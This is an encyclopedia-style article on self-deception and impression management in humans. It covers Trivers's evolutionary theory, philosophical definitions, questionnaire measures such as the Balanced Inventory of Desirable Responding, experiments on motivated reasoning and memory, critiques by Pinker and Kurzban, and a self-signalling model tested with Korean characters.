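# Self-deception and impression management as evolved functions of self-models

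## What are a self-model, self-deception and impression management?

Self-deception is holding a favourable false belief because it is favourable. Philosophers have written about it since Plato, and psychologists have tried to demonstrate it in experiments since the 1970s. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people who believe a flattering story about themselves tell it more convincingly, so natural selection may have favoured self-deception. The idea has been extended from single beliefs to a person's whole picture of herself, and recently to the descriptions that AI systems give of themselves. In everyday speech, people use several of the terms in this field interchangeably, but much of the argument depends on the differences between them.

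### Self-models

A self-model is an internal representation that a system, such as a person, animal or machine, has of itself. It guides what the system does and what it says about itself. Some self-models are used for control. For example, the brain keeps a running estimate of where the limbs are, which lets people scratch an ear in the dark. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain also contains a simplified model of its own attention, an "attention schema", and that this model leads people to claim they are aware. People can report little of what such models contain, and can't list the joint angles the hand used to reach the ear.

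The self-image is a person's picture of her abilities, motives and character that she can put into words. A self-report is what a person or an AI system says about its own states, traits or likely behaviour. Mistakes in a self-image do less harm than mistakes in a body model, at least in the short run. Someone who misjudges the length of her arm will miss the cup every time she reaches for it, but she may misjudge her own fairness or wit for years without a clear test, and other people's politeness hides much of the evidence. This allows errors to persist, though it does not explain why people tend to overestimate themselves.

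People do tend to rate themselves too highly. *Real Self-Deception*, by the philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), cites a survey of a million high school seniors in which 70% thought themselves above average in leadership and only 2% below. A quarter put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others, so at least 24 in every 25 of that group were wrong. Psychologists call it self-enhancement when people see themselves more positively than a stated standard, such as a test score or other people's ratings, warrants. Overconfidence is self-enhancement about one's own performance, rank or accuracy. The survey does not show self-deception, because a student could overrate herself innocently if she remembers her own kindnesses and never saw most of other people's.

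### Deceiver and deceived

Self-deception differs from ordinary error in having a motive. Gregg and Mahadevan (2014), in *Self Deception*, describe a husband who habitually cheats on his wife and swears that he loves only her. He does not admit the flaw because doing so would lower his self-esteem or bring him shame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition in which a motivation or emotion leads someone to acquire and maintain a false belief despite evidence to the contrary. The person may also behave as if partly aware of the truth. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything beyond this definition.

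Self-deception seems paradoxical if it works like deceiving someone else. A person who deceives another usually knows the truth and deliberately gets the other to believe the opposite. A self-deceiver would then have to believe something and its negation at the same time, which philosophers call the static paradox. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself without noticing the plan, since a trick seldom works on someone who sees it coming, and this is called the dynamic paradox. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

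The strong reading keeps the comparison with lying by dividing the mind into a part that knows the truth and a conscious part that does not. The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim made this reading precise by defining a self-deceiver as someone who holds two contradictory beliefs at once, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive that determines which one stays out of awareness. They tested for this by playing people recorded voices. Some listeners said that a voice was not their own while their skin responded as it does when people recognise themselves. Gur and Sackeim counted the denial as one belief and the skin response as evidence of the other. Mele objects that a bodily reaction need not amount to a belief, since the body may react to a sound at a lower threshold than the mind needs to recognise it. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the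 skin response may have reflected only familiarity.

Some philosophers instead explain self-deception as deceit spread over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who destroys the records of her wrongdoing and plants false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget. A year later she reads the diary and honestly believes she is innocent. This explanation avoids both paradoxes, but few people go to such lengths, and most self-deception seems to happen while the person still has the evidence.

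Mele's own reading is deflationary. In one ordinary sense, he points out, to deceive is just to cause a false belief, and people do that to each other by accident all the time. He offers four conditions which together are enough for someone to enter self-deception:

1. The belief she acquires is false.
2. She treats the relevant evidence in a way that her motives bias.
3. That biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way and not by some freak route.
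4. The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

Self-deception does not require an intention to deceive or a hidden part of the mind that knows the truth. In Mele's example, a journal has just rejected Don's article. Don hopes that the referees were wrong, reads their comments with that hope, and decides that they missed a subtle point. Some weeks later, when he is more impartial, he sees that they were right. He had not known all along that the article was bad and hidden this from himself.

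Mele relies on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that fits this picture well. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article that warned women to avoid caffeine because it was linked to breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. In a study with milder hazards, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were no more sceptical than the rest. A wish that the article be wrong explains all of these results without assuming that the women secretly believed it.

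Critics reply that a wish isn't enough to explain self-deception, because people want many things to be true but come to believe only some of them. The philosopher José Bermúdez argued that an intention to deceive oneself best explains which ones they believe. Mele answers that people test a belief more carefully when being wrong about it would harm them more, so they are more likely to accept a comforting falsehood if it would do them little harm. This answer seems sufficient for ordinary cases, though the strong reading may be needed for some stranger ones.

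The evolutionary theory does not depend on whether self-deception requires two contradictory beliefs. Trivers adopted Gur and Sackeim's two-belief definition in 1985, but Mele noted that his argument did not need it. Trivers argued that self-deception hides cues to deception, which are signs in the face, voice, body or wording that differ between liars and truth-tellers. An unconscious true belief does not help hide these cues and might even produce them. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel later took a broader view. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) treats self-deception as a number of different psychological processes. On this view, biased search, interpretation or memory is enough for self-deception, whether or not the person still holds the true belief unconsciously. This kind of self-deception is also easier to study, because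 an experimenter can watch a person skip unwelcome evidence.

### One candidate, two steps

Impression management is shaping what others believe about oneself, whether or not one believes it too. Suppose ten people apply for a job, and a fair test would rank one of them fifth. She believes she is third, and in the interview she says she is second.

Her belief that she came third, when she came fifth, is self-deception if she reached it by dwelling on her good answers and forgetting the bad ones because she wanted to have done well. If she believed it because the firm had sent her the wrong score, it would be plain error. The belief is also self-enhancement, because it is more favorable than her test result, and overconfidence, because it concerns her rank. Her claim that she came second is impression management, because she does not believe it and makes it for its effect on the interviewer.

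Impression management includes more than lying. If she had said "third" to impress him, she would have been managing an impression with a claim she believed. The interviewer hears only "second". Even if he later sees the test results, he learns only that her claim was three places too high, not how much of the exaggeration she believes. Researchers who rely on self-reports have the same difficulty separating what people believe about themselves from what they say to impress others.

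### Measuring the two separately

The best-known attempt to measure the two parts of the gap separately is the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus. The standard version has 40 statements, usually rated from 1 to 7. Twenty form a scale of self-deceptive enhancement, with items such as "I am fully in control of my own fate". The other twenty form an impression management scale, with items such as "I never take things that do not belong to me". According to *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (2025), the first set expresses confidence that people honestly hold but that exceeds their real abilities. The second describes implausibly good conduct, so anyone who claims a lot of it may be tailoring the answers. Paulhus's scoring gives a point only for a 6 or a 7 because extreme answers are more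 likely to indicate distortion, as Paulhus, Harms and colleagues explain in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003). If the questionnaire worked as intended, the candidate's enhancement score would reflect her step from fifth to third, and her impression management score the step from third to second.

The scores do change with people's motives. In *Testing the Level of Social Desirability During Job Interview on White-Collar Profession*, Preiss, Mejzlíková and colleagues (2015) gave the questionnaire to 58 people in the last stage of selection as Czech judges, prosecutors or court executors. On both scales, they scored higher than 56 volunteers with nothing at stake. If the enhancement scale records only what people sincerely think, a job selection should not raise it, so the candidates were probably faking some of their confidence. However, the groups contained different people, and confident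 people may be more likely to apply. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* avoids that problem by following the same army officer trainees over time. They generally scored higher as applicants than they did three years later, but their order relative to one another stayed fairly stable, so the scores also reflect something lasting about the person.

High impression management scores may reflect lasting virtue. Paulhus and colleagues acknowledge that when someone denies ever swearing, it is hard to know whether the denial is honest. Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding*, gave a 16-item version to 1,887 people in Sweden and found that managers and nurses scored higher on impression management than prison inmates. One item concerns having taken advantage of someone, which an inmate may candidly admit and a nurse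 may truthfully deny. Among the managers, nurses and other workers, impression management also correlated at 0.27 with honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes sincerity. The researchers stress that this does not prove that high scorers answered honestly, and the measure of honesty was another questionnaire.

Behaviour is better evidence, but it is mixed. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) describes experiments in which people with high impression management scores cheated less than others, which suggests virtue. In one of those experiments, however, the high scorers also gave away more when the money was imaginary than when it was real, which suggests they wanted to look generous. Lanz and colleagues then pooled 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people, who had filled in a scale of this kind and played economic games in which they could be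 generous or selfish. They reasoned that high scorers would be less generous than others if they were exaggerating and more generous if they were truly virtuous. The correlation between scores and generosity was 0.04, close to zero, and they advise researchers to stop using the scales. Their reasoning is slightly hasty, because people who exaggerate by the same amount at every level of real generosity would also produce a correlation of about zero. Even so, an investigator cannot tell from a high score whether a person is exaggerating or virtuous.

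A further flaw in the design is that the two scales differ in subject. The enhancement items mostly concern agentic traits (competence and status), while the impression management items mostly concern communal traits (warmth and morality). Dåderman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scales (0.015), but this might reflect the difference in subject rather than a separation of sincere from insincere exaggeration. People can fool themselves about either kind of trait. Paulhus and John (1998), in *Egoistic and moralistic biases in self-perception*, describe a "superhero" self-image and a "saint-like" one, and treat both as self-deceptive. Paulhus later devised four measures that cross the level of awareness with the type of trait, but the Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* page says that the confounding of style (exaggeration) with content (real character) "has yet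 to be solved".

His alternative is to ask about things that do not exist. The over-claiming questionnaire lists 150 names, events, books and products, 30 of them invented, and people rate how well they know each. Nobody can truthfully claim to know an invented author, so the method gives a firm standard for self-enhancement, and real knowledge is no longer mistaken for exaggeration. In a trial with 44 students, Paulhus and colleagues found that the tendency to claim familiarity correlated 0.40 with how much general knowledge the students thought they had. Like the interviewer, however, researchers cannot tell from this method alone whether a person who claims to know the invented author believes the claim.

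### Selected functions and by-products

People may deceive themselves without having evolved to do so. A trait's selected function is the effect that helped ancestors with the trait leave more offspring, and so explains why selection kept it. A by-product is a trait that exists because it comes with something else that selection favoured. The heart's selected function is to pump blood, and its thump is a by-product of the pumping. Doctors find the thump useful, but hearts did not evolve to make it. A selected trait can also stop being useful. A strong taste for sugar probably helped people who had to look for ripe fruit, but it does harm now that supermarkets make sugar easy to get.

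An experiment showing that overconfident candidates get more job offers would establish a benefit of overconfidence in present-day interviews. To call that benefit the selected function, we would need reasons to think that something like it existed in ancestral groups and outweighed the harm of being wrong about oneself. We would also want to find features of self-deception that this effect explains and other effects do not. Theories that start from good moods face the same difficulty. An article in Scientific American points out that feeling good does not by itself affect survival or reproduction, so these theories still have to explain how good moods led to more offspring.

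Trivers and von Hippel's interpersonal hypothesis is that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive or persuade others. On an intrapersonal account, it serves the person's own mood, motivation or decisions. On a by-product account, it is a side effect of ordinary habits of thought, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms a hunch, and neither benefit explains why it exists. The two benefits can occur together, since a belief that steadies a job candidate's nerves may also win over the interviewer. An experiment that finds one benefit therefore does not rule out the other.

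## Why would selection favour a false view of oneself?

### The cost of false beliefs

Natural selection should favour accurate beliefs, because an animal that misjudges a jump or mistakes a predator for a bush is less likely to leave offspring. The human senses fit this expectation well. In *Deceit and Self-Deception* (2011), Trivers points out that people see in colour and in depth and pick out fine patterns, and he is puzzled that they then distort the information once it reaches the brain. People repress painful memories, invent false ones, justify their bad behaviour and accuse others of faults that are their own.

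Self-deception can lead to serious losses. A job candidate who ranked fifth but believes she ranked third may turn down a decent offer while she waits for a better one. Trivers reports that men are more prone to overconfidence than women and do correspondingly worse at trading stocks, where traders seldom have anyone to deceive. In 1982, he and Huey Newton published an analysis of how the crew's self-deception may have contributed to the crash of Air Florida Flight 90.

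Trivers sees only a little truth in the idea that selection favours flattering beliefs because they make people happy. He asks why, even if happy people leave more offspring, evolution would produce happiness in such a risky way. Someone who was cheerful by temperament would get the same benefit while seeing the facts correctly.

Trivers looked for the benefit of self-deception in dealings with others. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), he could see almost nothing that an organism living alone would gain by misrepresenting the world to itself. The one possible exception he allowed was a hopeful view of the future, which might help even a solitary animal, though he wondered whether to call this self-deception or just optimism.

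### Trivers's argument

Trivers recalls that he had the idea in 1972 while working on conflict between parents and offspring. A parent and child share only half their genes, so what is best for the parent's reproduction is not always best for the child's. He realised that they could conflict over the child's personality as well as over food and care. For example, a parent might gain by convincing a daughter that she is naturally the helpful one in the family, and might be more convincing by believing it too.

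He published the general argument in 1976, in a single sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. It has three steps:

1. Animals often gain by deceiving one another, so deceit is a basic part of animal communication.
2. Deceit harms those who fall for it, so selection favours animals that can spot it.
3. Animals that know they are deceiving may betray this by subtle signs, so selection also favours deceivers who are unaware of some of the facts and of some of their own motives.

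Trivers concluded that it was naive to expect evolution always to produce nervous systems with ever more accurate pictures of the world.

Selection could have made liars harder to detect by making them calmer, without giving them false beliefs about themselves. Trivers replies that a liar can't easily hide the signs of lying. If she tries to hide her nerves, she tenses up, which raises the pitch of her voice, and trying to control the pitch may raise it further. Lying also takes mental effort, and he sees no obvious way to reduce it except by making more of the process unconscious. However, he also reports that people can tell a well-rehearsed lie faster than the truth, so practice may be enough for some lies, without any false belief.

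In his textbook *Social Evolution* (1985), Trivers listed some signs of deception, such as shifty eyes, sweaty palms and a croaky voice, and argued that language had greatly increased the opportunities for deceit. In 2000 he described the conscious mind as partly a "social front". Other people attend mostly to what someone consciously says and does, so the false version goes into consciousness and the truth, if the mind keeps it at all, stays outside. This would explain why the false version is the conscious one, when we might expect a mind that stored both to keep the true one conscious, where it could guide decisions.

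Trivers also extended the idea well beyond lies. People exaggerate how helpful and capable they are, give innocent accounts of their own intentions, and hold theories about their relationships that favour themselves. A husband and wife may agree that one of them is generous and the other selfish, but disagree about which. People may also commit small selfish acts without noticing. Trivers discovered that for at least 40 years he had been unknowingly pocketing pens, lighters and other people's small belongings, including a school principal's keys. He suggests that his ignorance let him deny the thefts convincingly and kept them from disturbing the conversation. But he also pocketed his own chalk during lectures and had none left to write with, which looks at least as much like absent-mindedness as like an evolved strategy.

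By 2011 he was arguing that the main function of self-deception is "offensive", meaning that it serves to fool others, and that it is older than language. Before two animals fight, each judges how confident the other is. An observer can often see when an animal is puffing itself up, but confidence is internal and so easier to fake. An animal that overestimates itself is probably more likely to make its rival back down than one that knows it is bluffing.

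Hardly anyone had tested these ideas by then. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, Trivers, a theorist, did not test his own proposal until he met von Hippel, and the theory was not well known among psychologists. Trivers died on 12 March 2026, aged 83. Skeptic's *Robert L. Trivers, Evolutionary Biologist Who Transformed the Science of Social Behavior* (2026) credits him with four papers between 1971 and 1974 that permanently changed how biologists understood cooperation and conflict.

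### Four benefits

Von Hippel and Trivers name four benefits of self-deception. The main one is that people who believe what they say do not show the cues to deception that come from knowing it is false. This benefit exists only if the claim is false and a listener might detect that from the speaker's behaviour.

Self-deception also saves mental effort. A liar has to hold back the truth, tell a story that fits what the listener knows, and remember it afterwards, while someone who believes the story can just tell it. This benefit overlaps with the main one, because signs of effort such as a long pause can give a liar away. But it would help even if nobody was looking for cues, because the speaker could give more attention to the rest of the conversation. Von Hippel and Trivers say that self-deception eliminates the effort, which may be too strong, since Trivers had earlier counted an inefficient,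 fragmented mind among its drawbacks. The saving is clearest when a person has avoided learning the truth and so has nothing to suppress.

Another benefit of self-deception is milder punishment if others discover the deception. The self-deceiver can truthfully say that she did not mean to mislead anyone. A liar can say the same thing, so the benefit depends on whether the accusers can tell self-deceivers from liars.

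The remaining benefit is that self-deception lets people show more confidence than their abilities warrant, which von Hippel and Trivers say brings many social advantages. An overconfident job candidate who tells no specific lie still misleads an interviewer if he takes her confidence as a sign of ability. Trivers understands confidence in animal contests the same way. But some rewards of confidence may not depend on deceiving others. Colleagues may enjoy working with a confident person, and the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler have modelled contests in which overconfidence is advantageous without any bluffing.

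Hiding cues, saving effort and softening punishment all involve deceiving someone, but the rewards of confidence may not. An experiment finding that overconfident people get more jobs or friends would therefore support the claim about confidence without showing that self-deception helps people get away with lies.

### When believing beats lying

Some simple arithmetic makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that two candidates make the same exaggerated claim to an interviewer. One is lying, and the other has talked herself into believing it. Each wins a prize *V* if the interviewer accepts the claim, and pays a penalty *P* if he sees through it. He sees through the liar with probability *p* and through the believer with probability *q*. The believer also pays a cost *C*, because she acts on her false belief outside the interview as well. On average they can expect:

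- Liar: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pP*
- Believer: (1 − *q*)*V* − *qP* − *C*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the condition under which believing beats lying:

(*p* − *q*) × (*V* + *P*) > *C*

Selection favours the false belief only if the drop in the chance of detection, multiplied by the sum of the prize and the penalty, exceeds the loss from acting on that belief. The prize and the penalty are added because a candidate who escapes detection wins the prize and also avoids the penalty.

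In an invented case, the prize is 10, the penalty is 5 and the harm from the false belief is 2. The interviewer sees through the liar 40% of the time. The table shows what happens if he sees through the believer 10% or 35% of the time.

| | Chance of detection | Expected prize | Expected penalty | Cost of the belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 40% | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Believer, much harder to detect | 10% | 9 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
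| Believer, slightly harder to detect | 35% | 6.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.75 |

A 30-point drop in the chance of detection is worth 4.5, well above the 2 lost by believing. A 5-point drop is worth only 0.75, so the believer would do better to lie. With these stakes, believing is better than lying only if it lowers the chance of detection by more than about 13 points.

A detection rate of 40% could plausibly apply to liars. Trivers cites interviews in which Americans thought that others detect 20% of their lies and may detect another 20%. But the hypothesis depends on how much less often people are detected when they believe their own false claims, and in most experiments strangers do little better than chance at telling lies from truth by watching the speaker. If liars seldom give themselves away, believing what one says can't reduce detection much.

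The other benefits could make up for a small difference in detection. Suppose the interviewer sees through the believer 35% of the time, but the penalty for an honest mistake is 3 instead of 5. The believer's total rises to 3.45, which is still less than the liar's 4. If the mental effort of lying also takes 1 off the liar's total, it falls to 3, which is lower than the believer's.

Both strategies also have to yield more than honesty. If an honest candidate could expect 5 in the original example, lying would not be worthwhile, but believing the false claim would be, at 6.5. Self-deception could therefore lead people to mislead others when a deliberate lie would not be worthwhile.

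Selection against self-deception depends only on the harm it does to the self-deceiver and, because they share her genes, her relatives. Trivers observes that other people tend to suffer more than their share of the harm. A ruler who wrongly expects to win a war may survive losing it, while many of his soldiers die. A belief can therefore do great harm overall and still benefit the person who holds it.

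Selection can also favour a deception that seriously harms the deceiver, if the stakes are high enough. Trivers describes stick insects whose bodies have become so thin that they often have room for only one of a pair of organs, such as a single ovary. An insect that a predator spots is killed, so even a slightly better disguise may make up for the loss of an ovary. Few human exaggerations have such high stakes, though a bluff before a fight might.

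Self-deception may become less useful as it spreads. Trivers notes that a new form of deception is rare at first, and its victims have no defence against it, but defences spread as it becomes common. If most candidates sincerely overrated themselves, interviewers would be better off ignoring sincerity and asking for test results. Tests would expose self-deceived candidates as easily as liars, so the self-deceived would lose their advantage and still suffer the consequences of their error.

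### What the hypothesis predicts

The condition leads to several predictions about when people should deceive themselves:

- They should do it more when they have someone to persuade. With no listener there is nothing to win, and only the cost remains.
- They should do it more when a listener would probably detect a lie from the speaker's behaviour. If the listener can check the facts, self-deception offers no protection.
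- They should do it more when the prize for success or the penalty for detection is large.
- They should do it more when acting on the error is cheap. Overrating one's wit is safer than overrating one's ability to swim across a river.

All of these depend on a further prediction, that listeners believe self-deceivers more often than they believe liars. In 2000 Trivers suggested testing this by adapting the methods of lie-detector research to see when self-deception makes deception harder to detect, either by machine or by people alone.

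The exaggerations should also be moderate, since a wild one would convince nobody and would do more harm if acted on. Trivers finds support for this in an experiment. Researchers blended photographs of participants' faces 20% of the way towards attractive or unattractive faces, and the participants then searched for themselves among photographs of 11 other people. They found the flattering version in 1.86 seconds, the true one in 2.08 and the unflattering one in 2.16. When they saw a full range of versions, they chose the one that was 20% more attractive as the best likeness. Trivers infers that a 30% improvement would be implausible and that a 10% improvement would not gain the full advantage. The experiment measured a modest bias, but as Trivers describes it, it didn't test whether other people would have accepted a larger one, so his explanation for the size of the bias is a guess.

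The hypothesis also implies that self-deception need not be flattering. Someone who would gain by seeming weak, perhaps by getting help or avoiding a fight, should sometimes come to believe that she is weak. Trivers says that animals and people do occasionally play themselves down. Such cases would be especially useful evidence, because the theory that people deceive themselves to feel good does not predict them.

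The predictions about when people deceive themselves assume that they do it more when it is more likely to help them. Selection might instead have produced a fixed habit of self-flattery, which was useful on average in small groups where someone was nearly always watching. Overconfident stock traders would then be following a social habit in a setting where it only loses them money. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because people would deceive themselves even when they had nobody to persuade, as they also would if self-deception only made them feel better. An experiment showing that people deceive themselves no more when they expect to persuade someone would count against the flexible version of the hypothesis, but a fixed habit would still be possible.

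## How can one mind deceive itself?

Nobody can decide to believe that she came third when she knows she came fifth. People ordinarily form beliefs by looking for evidence, interpreting it, remembering it and explaining their own behaviour, and a wish can change a belief only by influencing these steps. Psychologists have found biases at each step, and some of them don't require people to hide from themselves anything they already know.

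### From search to memory

People can favour a conclusion by choosing when to stop looking. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, in Decision Science News, recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez offered people a saliva test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some people that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who hoped to see green watched it longer before accepting the result.

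They may have waited because the result surprised them as well as because they disliked it. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* points out that a patient might seek a second opinion on a dire diagnosis just because the disease is rare. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, participants saw televisions and telephones and judged which of the two a factory made. The same conclusion was good news for some participants and bad news for others. Those under threat needed to see fewer televisions than a control group to conclude that the factory made televisions, but only if they did not want that to be true. People's resistance to bad news therefore varies with their circumstances.

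People also search for evidence in a biased way when they aren't judging anyone's merits. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people made a choice about what they saw and then looked more at the option they had chosen, especially if they felt confident. This made them more likely to stick with a wrong answer. The bias disappeared when the experimenters controlled what they looked at. A job candidate who thinks she did well may keep going over her good answers out of the same habit, whatever first gave her that impression.

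People can interpret vague evidence in their own favour. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which people moved a cursor to a dot as fast as they could. The experimenters then told some players that fast movers tended to be more intelligent, and told others the opposite. When the feedback was only "fast", "slow" or "normal", the first group now moved faster than the second, and everyone denied that the information had affected them. When the experimenters reported exact speeds, the groups did not differ. This fits the view in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a reasonable-looking justification.

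People can remember their past behaviour as better than it was. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 3,190 people, who each split money with five anonymous partners. The researchers later paid them to recall accurately how much they had given on average. In most of the experiments, participants had first said what they considered a fair amount. Those who gave less than this tended to remember giving more than they had, while those who met their own standard showed no such bias, even if the standard was low.

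Participants who gave more than they thought fair did not remember giving less, as they should have if people with hazy memories just assumed they had done what they thought was fair. The bias also disappeared in an experiment where the researchers dictated the amounts, so participants were not responsible for them. This suggests a motive, though it may partly have been a wish to look good to the researchers, since people who aren't responsible also have nothing to be embarrassed about. The payment for accuracy makes that less likely. Many people showed no bias. In the experiment where every percentage point of error reduced the payment, only 64 of the 143 people who gave less than they thought fair misremembered at all.

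People also give themselves innocent explanations of their motives. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe an experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to hold a hand in cold water until they could no longer stand the pain. The participants then heard about an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Some heard that people with the condition tolerate cold better after exercise, and others heard the opposite. After a minute on an exercise bike, they repeated the cold-water test, and most changed their time in the direction they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart. The minority who admitted trying to influence the result were pessimistic about their hearts, so the test could reassure only people who did not think they had cheated.

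### Conscious and unconscious

Von Hippel and Trivers explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by pointing to dissociations, in which two parts of a person's mental life don't match. Conscious memories can differ from unconscious ones. For example, a candidate who has often told a polished story about leaving her last job may no longer recall the quarrel that led her to leave, but still tense up when she hears her old manager's name. Conscious attitudes can also differ from unconscious ones. An interviewer may sincerely say that men and women make equally good leaders, yet be quicker to match men's names with words for leadership in a timed sorting task.

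Von Hippel and Trivers also distinguish controlled mental processes, which take attention and effort, from automatic ones, which do not. A woman trying to listen to a friend may, out of habit, keep steering the conversation back to her own achievements, and she can honestly deny that she meant to show off.

These dissociations show that people can sincerely say one thing while something else influences what they do, but not that the unconscious part is the true one. The interviewer's quick associations may come from stereotypes he has met and rejects, just as a listener's skin may respond to a familiar voice without any belief about whose it is. Huang and Bargh (2011) also doubt that automatic processes evolved to deceive anyone. They argue that goals guided behaviour before a central "self" evolved, and that these goals can still operate independently and produce results that mislead the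 person. Self-deception would then be a by-product of how people pursue goals.

### Does the truth have to be stored?

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts Trivers's argument that self-deception could have evolved because listeners look for lies, but thinks that psychologists apply it too widely. He argues that self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one distorted, and that the part of the mind with the accurate version must control what the other part learns. The distorted version impresses other people, while the accurate one keeps the person in touch with reality. An inaccurate thermostat has only one representation, so it is wrong but not self-deceived. Pinker asks whether there is any evidence that the people who picked out flattering photographs of themselves also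 had a more accurate picture of their faces stored in the brain.

He also argues that a false belief makes no sense as a way to motivate oneself. Suppose someone always dresses too warmly. If she reset her thermometer to show 70°F when it is 65°F, she would dress correctly. But the thermometer would also show 35°F when it is 30°F, and she would leave her potted plants outside to freeze. It would be better to change her rule about when to put on a sweater.

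Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying, but a person acts only on chances above 50%. Evolution could make her believe the chance is 70%, or it could lower her threshold to 30%. Lowering the threshold gets her to act without distorting other decisions that use the same estimate. A job candidate who needs courage to apply would be better off with a lower threshold than with an inflated opinion of herself. This is a good objection if evolution could change the threshold as easily as the belief. Pinker allows that the brain may not be optimally designed, but says that anyone who relies on this possibility can explain any fact after the event.

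In *Two problems with "self-deception"*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban (2011) agrees that being wrong can be socially useful, but doubts that there is a single self to deceive. He thinks the mind is modular, made up of specialised systems. If these systems share only some of their information, one may record that the candidate came fifth while another, which supplies what she says, records that she came third. This is no more paradoxical than two departments of a company keeping different figures. But it is then misleading to say that the candidate has deceived herself, because no single believer both knows the truth and believes otherwise.

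Von Hippel and Trivers can accept most of Kurzban's picture, since the dissociations they describe already divide the mind. The remaining dispute is largely about the word "self". Their disagreement with Pinker is more substantial. They count biased search and interpretation as self-deception, so they do not require the mind to store the truth. The saliva test fits their view, because the people staring at the strip had no accurate result to hide.

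The cold-water experiment is harder to explain without assuming that the mind stores the truth somewhere. Mele suggests that the desire for a healthy heart led people to change how long they tolerated the cold and to believe that they were not doing so on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever changed this time must also have registered how long they would naturally have lasted. However, a person might register an urge to pull her hand out and resist it without believing, at any level, that she was cheating.

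Mijović-Prelec and Prelec have better evidence from a patient who, after a stroke, seemed unaware of details on the left. When asked whether a target was present, the patient answered "no" much faster when a target was on the left than when there was none. Someone who had seen nothing should have kept searching, so the patient's brain had probably detected the target. This supports the idea that a person can register something and sincerely deny it, but the evidence comes from one patient with brain damage and doesn't involve a flattering self-image.

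Storing the truth would also change the benefits and harms of self-deception. If the candidate could use her real rank when deciding whether to accept an offer, she would lose less by believing a false one. But the truth might then show in her voice and face.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec propose that people deceive themselves much as they deceive others, by doing and saying things that make a good impression. They describe a doctoral student who had nothing to show for about six years' work, but announced to friends that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When one friend said she never would, she threw her sherry in his face. She may have come to believe her own announcements, or she may have known that her prospects were poor and been angry that he had said so.

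In their model, one mental process chooses actions, including statements. Another observes those actions and infers what the person is like, but has no direct access to the motives behind them. It produces emotions that match the inference, such as relief or worry. An action therefore has two kinds of value:

Total value = outcome value + *λ* × diagnostic value

The outcome value is what the person gets from the action itself. The diagnostic value is how favorable the action is as evidence about her, and *λ* is the weight on diagnostic value. Keeping a hand in cold water has a low outcome value because it hurts, but it has a high diagnostic value for someone who thinks it indicates a healthy heart.

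The model has three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what the student does, stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief determines how she feels afterwards. She attempts self-deception when she says something that differs from her deep belief, and succeeds if her experienced belief matches what she said. This happens if she takes her own words at face value. If she knows why she says them, she discounts them, but she may still feel compelled to say them. Saying "I will finish on time" would then give her little comfort, but saying "I will not finish" would convince her entirely. By repeating the optimistic statement, she at least keeps the question open.

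Eighty-five Princeton students who did not know Korean took part in a test of the model. They first classified 100 Korean characters as more male-like or more female-like, earning two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then went through the same characters in a different order, guessing the "sex" of each before it appeared and classifying it again once they saw it. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification, but did not learn their results until the end. One group could also win a $40 bonus for the most accurate guesses, and the other for the most accurate classifications.

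A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. Deciding this could not make her guess correct and would probably lose her money, but it could make her feel closer to winning.

The model predicts when she will do it. Let *a* be the value to her of a correct guess and *c* the value of a correct classification, including what each adds to her hopes of the bonus. Suppose that deep down she is certain that the character is female. By calling it male, she gives up *c*. If she is fully aware of her motive, her answer tells her nothing, so the chance that she guessed correctly still seems to be 50%. If she calls the character female, that chance falls to zero. The false answer is therefore worth giving if

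0.5 × *λa* > *c*, or equivalently *λ* > 2*c*/*a*

Self-deception should be more common when guesses earn a larger reward and rarer when classifications do, and the results matched this prediction. The table shows how often students changed their original classification in a way that confirmed or contradicted their guess.

| | Bonus for guesses | Bonus for classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Changed it and confirmed the guess | 23.4% | 18.3% |
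| Changed it and contradicted the guess | 8.6% | 11.7% |
| Difference | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |

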